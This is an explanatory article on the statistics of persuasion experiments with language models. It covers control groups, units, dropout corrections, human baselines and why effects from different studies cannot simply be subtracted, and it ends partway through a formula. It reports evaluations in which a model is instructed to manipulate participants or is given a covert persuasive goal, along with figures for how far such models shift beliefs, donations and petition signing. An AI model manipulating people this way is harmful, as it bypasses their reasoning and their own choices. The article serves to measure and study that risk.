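# Comparing persuasion effect sizes across human-subject studies of language models

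## How a persuasion experiment produces a number

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent case for almost any position. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have run dozens of experiments to measure how much such writing changes people's minds. A model writes a message or holds a conversation in favour of some view, and the researchers compare its audience's opinions with those of similar people who got something else. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, reviewed this work across politics, public health, online shopping, misinformation and charitable giving. They treat persuasion as a deliberate attempt to shift someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour toward a chosen position.

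A persuasion experiment measures the persuasive effect, which is the average outcome among participants assigned to persuasion minus the average outcome among those assigned to a comparison condition. A participant whose mind the model tries to change is called a persuadee, and the comparison condition is whatever the other participants got instead. Because the effect is a difference between two groups, it depends on what the comparison group experienced as much as on what the model wrote.

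### From recruitment to subtraction

The large studies recruit participants from online panels of people who are paid to answer surveys. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited the 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* through one such platform, Prolific. Each recruit first had to pass a short writing test, which is a sensible filter when the treatment is a typed conversation.

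Persuadees next state their attitude before anyone tries to change it. In that experiment, each of them drew one political issue at random, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in a text box. Several ratings of the same issue give a steadier measure than one because a careless answer to a single item matters less.

Researchers then randomly assign which participants meet the persuader, and the rest of the experiment depends on this step. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them must come from the treatment or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

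Researchers treat the comparison group in different ways. Some give it nothing. Others use an active control, in which participants do something similar but not persuasive, such as chatting with a model about a neutral topic. Others give participants a static message, which is a fixed persuasive text they cannot reply to, or have a person argue for the same position as the model.

The persuasion usually happens in a chat. Researchers give the model a hidden instruction that names the stance to argue for and often a strategy. In the study by Hackenburg and his co-authors, chats ran from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Persuadees could leave after the second turn without losing their fee. Immediately after the chat, they rated the same three statements again. In a few studies, researchers also ask persuadees again weeks or months later.

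People who quit partway can bias the comparison. If persuadees who dislike being argued with leave the persuasive chat, while nobody leaves the control group's small talk, the people who remain in the persuaded group are the more receptive ones and the measured effect is too large. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of persuadees dropped out after assignment, in places unevenly across groups. The team therefore reran its analyses assuming that none of the missing people had changed their minds, and the main results held. A later project by much the same team, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), lost 3.5 to 5 per cent and used a stricter check called Lee bounds. This method takes the group that lost fewer people and estimates the effect twice, once without that group's most favourable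 answers and once without its least favourable ones. The two estimates mark the range that uneven dropout could have produced.

### A worked example

Suppose that 200 people rate the statement "Local buses should be free" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Chance sends 100 of them to a model that argues for free buses and 100 to the same model for a chat about cooking. These averages are invented:

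| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 48 | 60 |
| Comparison | 51 | 53 |

The simplest estimate subtracts one final average from the other, 60 − 53, and gives 7 points. By bad luck, though, the persuaded group started 3 points lower, so 7 looks too small. One could subtract the two changes, 12 − 2, and get 10. That overshoots, because people's answers wander from one occasion to the next, and part of any gap at the start would have closed without help. A regression estimates from the data how much of a starting gap carries over:

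$$\text{after}_i = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{before}_i + \delta \cdot T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for everyone else, $\beta$ is the share of a starting difference that remains in the second answer, $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of person $i$'s second answer that the equation doesn't explain, and $\delta$ is the persuasive effect. If $\beta$ is 0.8, 2.4 points of a 3-point starting difference remain at the end, so the adjusted effect is 7 + 2.4 = 9.4.

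The confidence interval shows how much chance could have shifted that estimate. If the first and final answers within each group both have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 25 points, a $\beta$ of 0.8 means that the first answers leave a standard deviation of 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points unexplained. The standard error of the difference is then 15 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.1, and the 95 per cent interval is 9.4 ± 1.96 × 2.1, which runs from 5.2 to 13.6. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true effect.

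Without the first answers, the same 200 people would have yielded an estimate of 7 with an interval from 0.1 to 13.9. A persuasion experiment that skips the opening question therefore gives a less precise estimate. The other way to improve precision is to recruit more people, which is expensive because halving the width of an interval takes four times as many persuadees.

Published analyses add terms to this equation but keep its logic. In the 2026 project, persuadees could return for conversations on other issues, and one debater might argue with twenty people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) therefore added terms for the issue and for the number of chats the persuadee had already held, and gave each persuader and persuadee an individual offset. The offsets keep the analysis from treating twenty chats with one gifted debater as if they were with twenty different debaters.

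An interval of this kind reflects only chance variation within one experiment. A narrow interval does not mean that an experiment with a different comparison group or issue would produce a similar estimate.

### Three units and a measure of spread

A percentage point (pp) is one unit on a 0–100 attitude scale or one unit of a share expressed as a percentage. The effect in the example is 9.4 pp.

A standardized effect is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. It is usually called Cohen's *d*, or Hedges' *g* after a correction for small samples. With a standard deviation of 25, the bus example gives *d* = 0.38.

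An odds ratio, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. A value of 1 means no difference. If 60 of the 100 people in the persuasion group finish above the midpoint of the scale and 45 of the 100 in the other group do, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 45/55 = 0.82, and the ratio is 1.8.

All three figures describe the same imaginary experiment. A reader who saw only the 0.38 or only the 1.8 could not calculate the 9.4 without knowing the spread of the answers.

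Heterogeneity is the variation in true effects between studies, separate from the variation in results caused by chance. Statisticians report it as τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects in the effect's own units, and as I², the share of the observed variation that is not sampling error. If true effects are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 8 pp and a τ of 3 pp, about two-thirds of studies have a true effect between 5 and 11 pp.

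I² is harder to interpret because it depends on how large the studies are. With the same τ of 3 pp, I² would be about 67 per cent for studies the size of the bus experiment and about 95 per cent for studies ten times as large, even though the true effects would vary by the same amount in both cases.

### Six designs

Six research projects supply much of the evidence on how persuasive language models are, and no two of them follow quite the same recipe.

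The 2025 project is the largest. Researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and at universities in Britain and the United States, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 to learn what makes a model persuasive. They varied many things at once. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, then among the most advanced. In every chat, the model followed one of eight prompts, such as to tell stories or pack in facts. Some models had extra training for persuasion, and some received personal information about the person they were trying to persuade. The experiments covered 707 issues, starting with ten stances from opinion polls and later adding 697 more.

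Most participants talked with a model, a control group had no persuasive conversation, and in two of the experiments some people read a 200-word static message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed participants again one month after the first experiment. They acknowledge in the manuscript accepted by *Science* that they used a convenience sample, but weighting it to match the UK population by age, sex and education did not substantively change the key results.

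In the 2026 project the contest is between models and people. It comprises 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, across four experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The human side had five classes:

- 132 ordinary Prolific workers
- 87 workers whom the team had picked through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions
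- 43 of those same debaters after coaching on transcripts and on the model that had beaten them
- 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm (18 in the last experiment)

The study compared the debaters with six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another condition limited the models to a debater's typing speed and message length. Persuadees did not learn whether their partner was human. In the active control, persuadees chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

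The first three experiments measured attitudes on ten UK policy stances with three 0–100 items. In the fourth, persuadees decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. In September 2026 the team recontacted all the persuadees, roughly four and a half to ten months after most of the conversations. The team had preregistered the experiments, publicly committing to the analysis beforehand, but had not preregistered this follow-up.

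*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Its measure of success is broader and counts any change of belief or behaviour after the conversation, whatever the cause. The study tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in nine experiments covering public policy, personal finance and health.

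About a third of the participants talked to a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards. The cards, which served as the comparison, also favoured one side. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, but the analysis reduces the ratings to yes-or-no outcomes. For people who started on the other side, it records whether their belief flipped. For those who started neutral or in favour, it records whether their belief grew stronger.

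Participants also faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy task, they could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the finance task, they could stake a bonus on an investment strategy, and in the health task, they could trade a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Akbulut and colleagues report all these outcomes as odds ratios relative to the cards.

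*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The team randomly assigned people to a short conversation with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. A further experiment dealt with a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The main outcome was candidate preference, and the team also looked at likelihood of voting and choice of candidate. Referees of an earlier version described a 0–100 scale, more than 2,000 participants in the US presidential experiment and a second survey over a month later (*Nature*, *Peer Review File*). Participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), unlike the persuadees of the 2026 project.

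The other two studies are smaller. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo chatted for three rounds with people who already believed a conspiracy theory and answered the evidence each person had offered for it. The comparison group talked with the model about something unrelated. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants debated either GPT-4 or another participant by live text. In some debates, the opponent also had a little personal information about the person they were trying to persuade.

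| Study | Participants | Models | Format | Comparison condition | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 UK adults | 19, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta | Chat of 2–10 turns; some static messages | No persuasive conversation | Agreement with a policy stance, 0–100 | Immediate; one month (first experiment) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 persuadees | 6, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Chat of 2–10 turns | Neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o; five classes of human persuader | Agreement with a policy stance, 0–100; share of £1 donated | Immediate; about 4.5 to 10 months |
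| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people in the UK, US and India | Gemini 3 Pro | Chat of at least 5 turns | One-sided information cards | Belief flipped or strengthened; petitions, money and other choices | Immediate |
| Lin and colleagues | Over 2,000 in the US presidential experiment, plus samples in Canada and Poland | Several, including GPT-4o | Short chat, three rounds or more | Random draw between models for the two leading candidates | Candidate preference, 0–100; voting intentions | Immediate; over one month |
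| Costello and colleagues (2024) | 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory | GPT-4 Turbo | Three-round chat | Chat with the model on an unrelated topic | Belief in the theory, 0–100 | Immediate; up to two months |
| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | 900 people in the US | GPT-4 | Live text debate | Human opponent | Agreement with the debated claim, five-point scale | Immediate |

### Why people line the numbers up

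People want these figures largely to learn whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. Developers have begun to publish such tests when they release a model. The model card for Gemini 3, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports manipulation results obtained with the DeepMind method. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the trend matters because, if persuasiveness rises quickly with model size, whoever controls the largest models gains an advantage.

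No calculation from the published effects can show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is more persuasive, although researchers have tested both on thousands of people. The effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro is in percentage points relative to a neutral chat, on ten UK policy stances. The effects for Gemini 3 Pro are odds ratios relative to one-sided cards, for policies, investments and supplements in three countries. So subtracting an old model's effect in one study from a new model's effect in another does not reliably measure the trend in persuasiveness.

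Five choices that researchers make before the first persuadee arrives stand in the way:

1. The comparison condition sets the zero point, so an effect over a neutral chat includes everything persuasive that the model did, while an effect over a slanted text includes only what the model added to it.
2. The outcome measure decides which changes count, since a shift from 60 to 70 moves an average on a 0–100 scale but leaves a tally of flipped opinions where it was.
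3. The issue matters because people may have more room to move on a food supplement they have just heard of than on a presidential candidate they have watched for a decade.
4. The participants differ from study to study, and there is no guarantee that survey-takers in Britain, crowd workers in India and committed conspiracy believers respond alike to the same argument.
5. The delay before measurement changes the answer, because an attitude recorded as the chat window closes has had no time to drift back.

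## The comparison condition

In the free-bus example, the chat had a persuasive effect of 9.4 pp because the other hundred people had talked about cooking. If they had instead read a leaflet in favour of free buses that moved them 6 pp, the effect would have been 3.4 pp, even though the model would have written the same messages and its audience would have ended up just as keen on free buses.

Any shift in the comparison group's views is subtracted from the measured effect, and researchers choose what that group experiences. Some studies compare the model with no message at all, and others with a world-champion debater.

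### Silence and small talk

The simplest comparison group receives no persuasion. The effect measured against this group includes everything that results from encountering the chatbot, which is what a campaign wants to know if it would otherwise send nobody.

Unlike idle controls, participants in the persuasion group have spent several minutes typing to a chatbot and may have grown tired enough to quit. Either might change their second answers or who stays to give them. If the control group has a neutral chat instead, subtracting its opinion change from the persuasion group's removes these effects. But someone who has just read seven arguments for building more homes can still guess what the researchers hope to see, unlike someone who has chatted about holidays.

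*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) provides partial evidence on how much the choice between these baselines matters. The team ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on political topics in school lessons with 1,819. Each experiment had two neutral groups of just over 300 people each. One group had a six-turn chat with GPT-4 about board games, and the other read a short text on the same subject. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcomes, so the team merged them. The team estimated that the design could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp, so a large effect of merely chatting with a machine looks unlikely. Both groups had a task, however, so the comparison provides little evidence about fatigue or dropout. A neutral chat is the safer choice where the budget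 allows.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment that includes a test with no comparison group. Participants chose one of five books, and the researchers compared the share who picked a sponsored book with the 20 per cent expected from random picking. Across five conditions of about 400 people each, the share ranged from 22.4 per cent, which chance could easily produce, to 61.1 per cent. This benchmark requires no extra participants, but it assumes that people left alone would choose the five books equally often, which may not be true because readers have tastes. The weakest condition is a more believable baseline because real people made the choices. Measured against it, the strongest condition's effect is 38.7 percentage points instead of 41.1.

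### A page of text

A static message is a more demanding comparison than a control condition without persuasion, because both groups are exposed to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared 200-word messages to conversations with the model that wrote them by taking the difference between the two persuaded groups, without using the control group. Conversation was more persuasive than the static message by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5, they also excluded conversations in which the model had extra training for persuasion, because the version without that training had written the messages.

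The paper also expresses these gains over a static message as 41 and 52 per cent. If 2.94 pp is 41 per cent of the static message's effect, that effect was about 7.2 pp, and the same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 pp. The effect of a GPT-4.5 chat is therefore about 10.5 pp compared with no persuasion, but 3.6 pp compared with a static message written by GPT-4.5. The static message alone achieves about two-thirds of the chat's effect.

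The static message is the right comparison for a planner deciding whether a chatbot is worth more than a mailshot, or for a regulator worried about conversation in particular. It is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is overall, because the model also wrote the static message, and subtracting that message's effect removes part of the model's own persuasive effect.

Argyle and colleagues asked the same question and found almost no gain from conversation. Besides the neutral groups, their experiments had four persuasive conditions, all with GPT-4:

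- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the reader's background and views
- a six-turn chat in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no new arguments and tried to draw the case out of the participant

The model argued against each participant's starting view, or took one side or the other if the participant started in the middle. Effects averaged 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The direct chat did about as well as the single generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four conditions, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Hackenburg and his co-authors describe a sharp contrast with their own result.

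Sample size explains less of this difference than one might expect, because Argyle and colleagues could have detected a gain of 3 pp. But a conversation might multiply the effect of a message instead of adding a fixed amount to it. A gain of 41 to 52 per cent on effects of 2.5 to 4 pp would then be between 1.0 and 2.1 pp, which is close to the limit of what their experiments could detect. In that case, the two teams' findings about conversation may be consistent, and the disagreement would be over how far any AI argument moved people. Differences in the issues and participants are obvious possible explanations for that.

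This can't be the whole explanation, because the single messages in the American experiments did as well as the chats and sometimes better. The results showed no sign of even a small, unconfirmed advantage for the chats. The chats also differed between the teams. Argyle and colleagues required exactly six turns, and their treatments lasted a few minutes at most, while the British conversations averaged nine minutes.

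The instructions also differed. For the single message, Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert in writing persuasive messages for the public. For the direct chat, they told it to mimic how ordinary citizens try to persuade one another, and they gave it the participant's background, which it did not have when writing the single message. The two conditions therefore differ in style and personal information as well as format. A short chat in a citizen's style may contain no more argument than a full page in an expert's. In the British study, the most effective of the eight prompting strategies told the model to use many facts. Most likely, conversation helps when it contains more argument than a single message would, and the American chats did not contain much more.

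### Cards that already take a side

The one-sided information cards in the study by Akbulut and colleagues resemble a static message, but people wrote them to fit each domain. The cards looked like opinions summarised from search results in the policy task, analysts' arguments for and against a fund in the finance task, and reviews from a focus group in the health task.

The table covers the version of the model instructed to manipulate, and participants who began neutral or on the model's side. The odds ratios can be calculated from the counts.

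| Domain | Strengthened after the cards | Strengthened after the model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 99 of 588 (17%) | 316 of 644 (49%) | 4.8 |
| Public policy | 312 of 666 (47%) | 371 of 660 (56%) | 1.5 |
| Health | 315 of 546 (58%) | 333 of 567 (59%) | 1.0 |

The model strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health than in finance, but its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.0 for food supplements and 4.8 for investments. The difference arises because the health cards were much more persuasive than the finance cards.

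Akbulut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and note that the health cards were unusually effective. They also suggest that the model was less persuasive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants did rate the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Both explanations may be true, but the experiment had no group that went without persuasion, so it can't show how much each contributes, or how many of those 546 people would have grown surer of their supplement after reading nothing.

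In this design, an odds ratio below 1 means that a smaller share of participants strengthened their belief with the model than with the cards. It doesn't mean that the model put people off. When the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, the odds ratio against the cards was 0.73, yet 300 of 600 health participants strengthened their belief in the direction the model favored.

The argument for using slanted cards as the comparison is that people already see slanted reviews and campaign leaflets. A company that wants to know whether its assistant adds to the risk from such material should subtract the material's effect. The weakness is that the cards' persuasiveness depends on who wrote them, so another laboratory with less persuasive cards would get a larger effect from the same model. Akbulut and colleagues print their cards in full, so others can at least reuse them.

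A comparison group can also be persuaded in the opposite direction, as in the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, where the two groups talked to models supporting rival candidates. If each model moved its audience 2 points towards its own candidate, the two groups would finish 4 points apart. This design is useful for studying what happens when rival campaigns both have the technology, but treating the whole gap as the effect of one chatbot would double the estimate of that effect.

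### People as the yardstick

Comparisons with human persuaders attract the most attention and vary the most. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared several groups of human persuaders with one neutral chat and one pooled AI estimate, all on the same ten policy stances. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Human persuaders | Effect over a neutral chat, pp | AI's lead over them, pp |
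|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The two numbers in each row add up to 12.8 or 12.9, which is the AI's effect relative to the neutral chat. The AI's lead nearly halves from the top row to the bottom, entirely because its opponents are more persuasive.

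The human opponents differed in pay, preparation and rules as well as skill, so a "human baseline" combines all four. Random laypeople earned £12 an hour, had no notice of the issues, and could win £10 if they finished in the top tenth. The debaters earned £30 an hour with prizes of up to £1,000, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and voted on the stances that every group argued. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the best crowd workers. The gap over random laypeople is relevant to whether a firm could replace its casual online workers with a model, and the gap over debaters is relevant to whether AI has surpassed people who are very good at arguing.

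Averages could hide an exceptionally persuasive person, so the team also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The largest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments.

#### Why the debaters trail by 4.6 pp and by 6.0 pp

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also put the AI's lead over the elite debaters at 6.0 pp, with an interval from 4.6 to 7.4. Their other estimate of the lead, 4.6 pp, comes from a statistical model that pools all three attitude experiments and gives the AI a single estimate. The 6.0 pp figure comes from a version that estimates the AI's effect separately in each experiment, so it compares the debaters only with the AI tested alongside them in the first. The lead is larger because the estimate for the AI is higher, at about 14.3 pp if the debaters' estimate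 stays at about 8.3 pp.

The 6.0 figure is better for judging whether the debaters lost to the AI they faced, because random assignment makes groups alike within an experiment but not across experiments whose persuadees were recruited months apart. The pooled 4.6 is useful for comparing every human class against the same benchmark. Pooling also affects the canvassers' result. The AI averaged 13.9 pp over the first two experiments and 12.9 pp over all three, so it probably did worse in the third, where the canvassers worked. Measured within their own experiment, the canvassers would probably trail by a little less than 5.9. The team reports no meaningful variation between experiments, and the AI was more persuasive on either calculation.

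The same effect appears in the coaching results. Before the second experiment, the returning debaters spent about eight hours with the coaching tool, which also showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp, but the debaters improved by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. By subtraction, the other 0.9 pp of the narrowing came from a lower estimate for the AI in the second experiment.

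#### Slowing the machine down

The team also handicapped the AI. In the first experiment the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. For one condition in the second experiment, the researchers aimed for AI messages of 51 words with a delay of about 92 seconds. Models obey word limits only loosely, so the team reset each model's instructed length every day:

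$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length to ask for on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, the team asks for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words from then on. The final messages averaged 55 words.

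When the AI was restricted to a slower version, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 pp. Persuadees did not leave the restricted AI's conversations early, since these lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI and 4.7 for the coached debaters. However, the restriction reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

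Both comparisons are legitimate. The 4.1 pp is the better guide to what would happen if a model took over a debater's text chats, because no real campaign would make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before replying. The tie is the better guide to whether the model argues better than a debater when both work under the same limits, and on this evidence it does not. The chat rules also favoured the model, since human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. The researchers wanted to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and they concede that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down. Some of the human–AI gap therefore comes from typing speed.

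The handicap also matters for the dispute over static messages. If cutting the length and speed of an AI's replies removes 4.2 pp, a conversation made of short replies could easily lose its advantage over a static message that fills a page.

### Subtracting across studies

Readers often want a comparison that nobody has run. Suppose one study compares persuader A with condition C, and another compares persuader B with the same condition C. The difference between A and B then follows, because C cancels:

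$$A - B = (A - C) - (B - C)$$

If the studies are independent, the variances of the two estimates add, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_{A-C}^2 + SE_{B-C}^2}$$

Elite debaters and professional canvassers, for example, never took part in the same experiment, but each group's effect was measured against a neutral chat. The effect was 8.3 pp for the debaters and 6.9 pp for the canvassers, a difference of 1.4 pp. A 95 per cent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the debaters' interval of 6.8 to 9.7 gives a standard error of 0.74, and the canvassers' interval of 5.4 to 8.5 gives 0.79. The standard error of the difference is √(0.74² + 0.79²) = 1.08, which gives an interval of 1.4 ± 2.1, or −0.7 to 3.5. This interval includes zero, so the data don't show which group is more persuasive. Hackenburg and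 colleagues (2026) estimated both effects in one pooled model with shared neutral chats, so the errors are not fully independent and the formula probably overstates the uncertainty a little. For two separate studies the formula applies as it stands, and the difference always has a larger standard error than either estimate.

The calculation also requires the two studies to be similar in everything else that influences the effect, such as the issues and the participants. Both studies used the same ten stances and drew persuadees from the same panel.

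When the comparison conditions differ, they no longer cancel:

$$(A - C_1) - (B - C_2) = (A - B) - (C_1 - C_2)$$

Subtracting one study's effect size from another's mixes the difference the reader wanted with the difference between the two comparison groups, $C_1 - C_2$. Unless someone has measured $C_1 - C_2$, the result has no defined meaning.

The same problem can arise within a single paper. One could compare debaters and canvassers through the AI instead of the neutral chat. The AI leads the canvassers by 5.9 pp and the debaters by 4.6 pp, which puts the debaters 1.3 pp ahead of the canvassers and matches the first answer apart from rounding. But a reader who uses the other published figure for the AI's lead over the debaters, 6.0 pp, gets 5.9 − 6.0 = −0.1, which puts the two groups about level. The results differ because the 5.9 uses the AI estimate pooled over three experiments, while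 the 6.0 uses the estimate from the first experiment alone, and those two estimates are about 1.4 pp apart.

The error can be much larger when comparing results between papers. GPT-4.5 had an effect of 3.6 pp relative to a static message in 2025, while the AI models tested in 2025 and 2026 had an effect of 12.9 pp relative to a neutral chat. Nearly 7 points of that 9.3 pp difference come from using a static message as the comparison, not from a gain in persuasive power within about a year. Measured against people who had no persuasive conversation, GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.5 pp, which reduces the difference to 2.4 pp.

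Even the 2.4 pp is uncertain. It assumes that a neutral chat and the earlier study's control condition are equivalent baselines, which the board-game result makes plausible but doesn't prove. Also, every model in the later attitude experiments had the fact-heavy instructions that worked best in the earlier study, whereas GPT-4.5's 10.5 pp is an average over all eight sets of instructions.

If two studies use different comparison conditions, subtracting their effect sizes doesn't isolate the difference between the models. A third study can correct for this if it measures one comparison condition against the other, but its variance adds to the variance of the result. Testing the same anchor model in every new study can serve the same purpose. The study that reported odds ratios relative to information cards had no neutral group, so its own data can't link the cards to a neutral condition.

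Human persuaders are an unreliable baseline for comparing studies, even though many studies use them. Measured against the same neutral chat on the same issues, elite debaters had an effect 3.6 pp larger than random laypeople did. Two studies could both report that the same model "beat humans" but differ by that much in the size of its advantage because they hired different people. Any average of AI–human gaps has the same problem.

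## The outcome measure and its units

Two teams could test the same model on the same issue against the same neutral chat and publish different effects because one measured agreement with a policy and the other asked people to sign a petition for it. Even if both measured agreement, one might report the effect in points and the other in standard deviations or odds.

### From ratings to acts

The measure furthest from action is a rating of the message itself. Participants rate how convincing a text is, and researchers call the score perceived message effectiveness. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, for example, participants rated messages in favour of vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. GPT-4's messages scored higher than human ones when they dealt with stigma and side effects or appealed to what other people do,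 and lower when they explained how convenient the vaccine is. These scores don't measure whether any reader became more favourable towards the vaccine.

On an agreement scale, participants rate their view of the subject rather than the message. Noels and colleagues separate beliefs, which concern what is true, from attitudes, which concern what someone favours, but experimenters usually measure both by asking participants for a number before and after the message. One step on a five-point scale covers 25 pp and one step on a seven-point scale nearly 17, so a person whose view has shifted by 5 pp will often give the same answer. The average on a five-point scale can still shift by 5 pp if one person in five moves a whole step.

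Stated intentions are a little closer to action. Researchers ask whether someone plans to vote, watch a film or follow a piece of advice. This takes little effort, but Noels and colleagues caution that hypothetical intentions can be poor predictors of what people do.

Actions are the outcome measure closest to real-world behavior. Participants in these experiments have signed petitions, donated part of their pay, picked a sponsored book, and answered quiz questions with money at stake while a human or a model tried to influence them.

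Most evidence comes from measures of attitudes. When a study offered several measures, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, kept the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. Even so, only one of their 12 effect sizes measured behaviour and one measured intentions. They classed the other ten as attitudes, though two of those were ratings of how effective a message seemed.

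### How well ratings predict the rest

Ratings of how persuasive a message seems correlate with attitudes. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reports a correlation of 0.41 after correcting for measurement noise. Squaring that gives 0.17, so differences in ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in attitudes.

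That correlation comes from comparing people with one another. A developer choosing between two models needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating also changes attitudes more, which a correlation between people can't show. In an invented example, readers of message A rate it 6 out of 10 on average and finish with an average agreement of 60, while readers of message B rate it 5 and finish at 65. Within each group, every extra point of rating goes with 5 more points of agreement, so the correlation among readers is positive, yet the message with the higher average rating ends with lower average agreement.

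Researchers also dispute the direction of cause. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* used structural equation models, which compare how well rival causal chains fit the same correlations, on two samples of about 200 people who had seen fear appeals. The chain in which a high rating leads to persuasion fit better. This supports using ratings to test drafts, but it concerns what happens within one reader and doesn't show which of two messages persuades more.

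There are also signs that being convinced raises people's ratings of how their partner argued. When persuadees rated AI and professional canvassers on 14 statements about their partner's arguing, the AI scored higher on all 14. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

Studies that compare ratings with outcomes closer to action have found only a loose match. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated messages tailored to their personalities as persuasive, but the messages had smaller and less consistent effects on what people were willing to pay or donate. They also review an experiment in which telling people that an AI had written some advice lowered the advice's perceived competence without making people less willing to follow it.

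*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 versions of a chatbot that asked people to sign a petition. After the chat, participants rated how much they had learned from it. Versions with higher ratings tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they were no better at getting signatures (a correlation of −0.15).

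### Points and standard deviations

Researchers standardize effects to compare results from different scales, but the result depends on which standard deviation they divide by. A shift of 5 percentage points gives *d* = 0.17 among people whose answers have a standard deviation of 30, and 0.25 among people whose answers have a standard deviation of 20. The model moved both groups equally far, but the second figure is larger by half because the people in that group disagreed with one another less.

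Some analysts divide instead by the standard deviation of change scores, meaning each person's second answer minus the first. If the two sets of answers have the same standard deviation and a correlation of $r$, then

$$SD_{\text{change}} = SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

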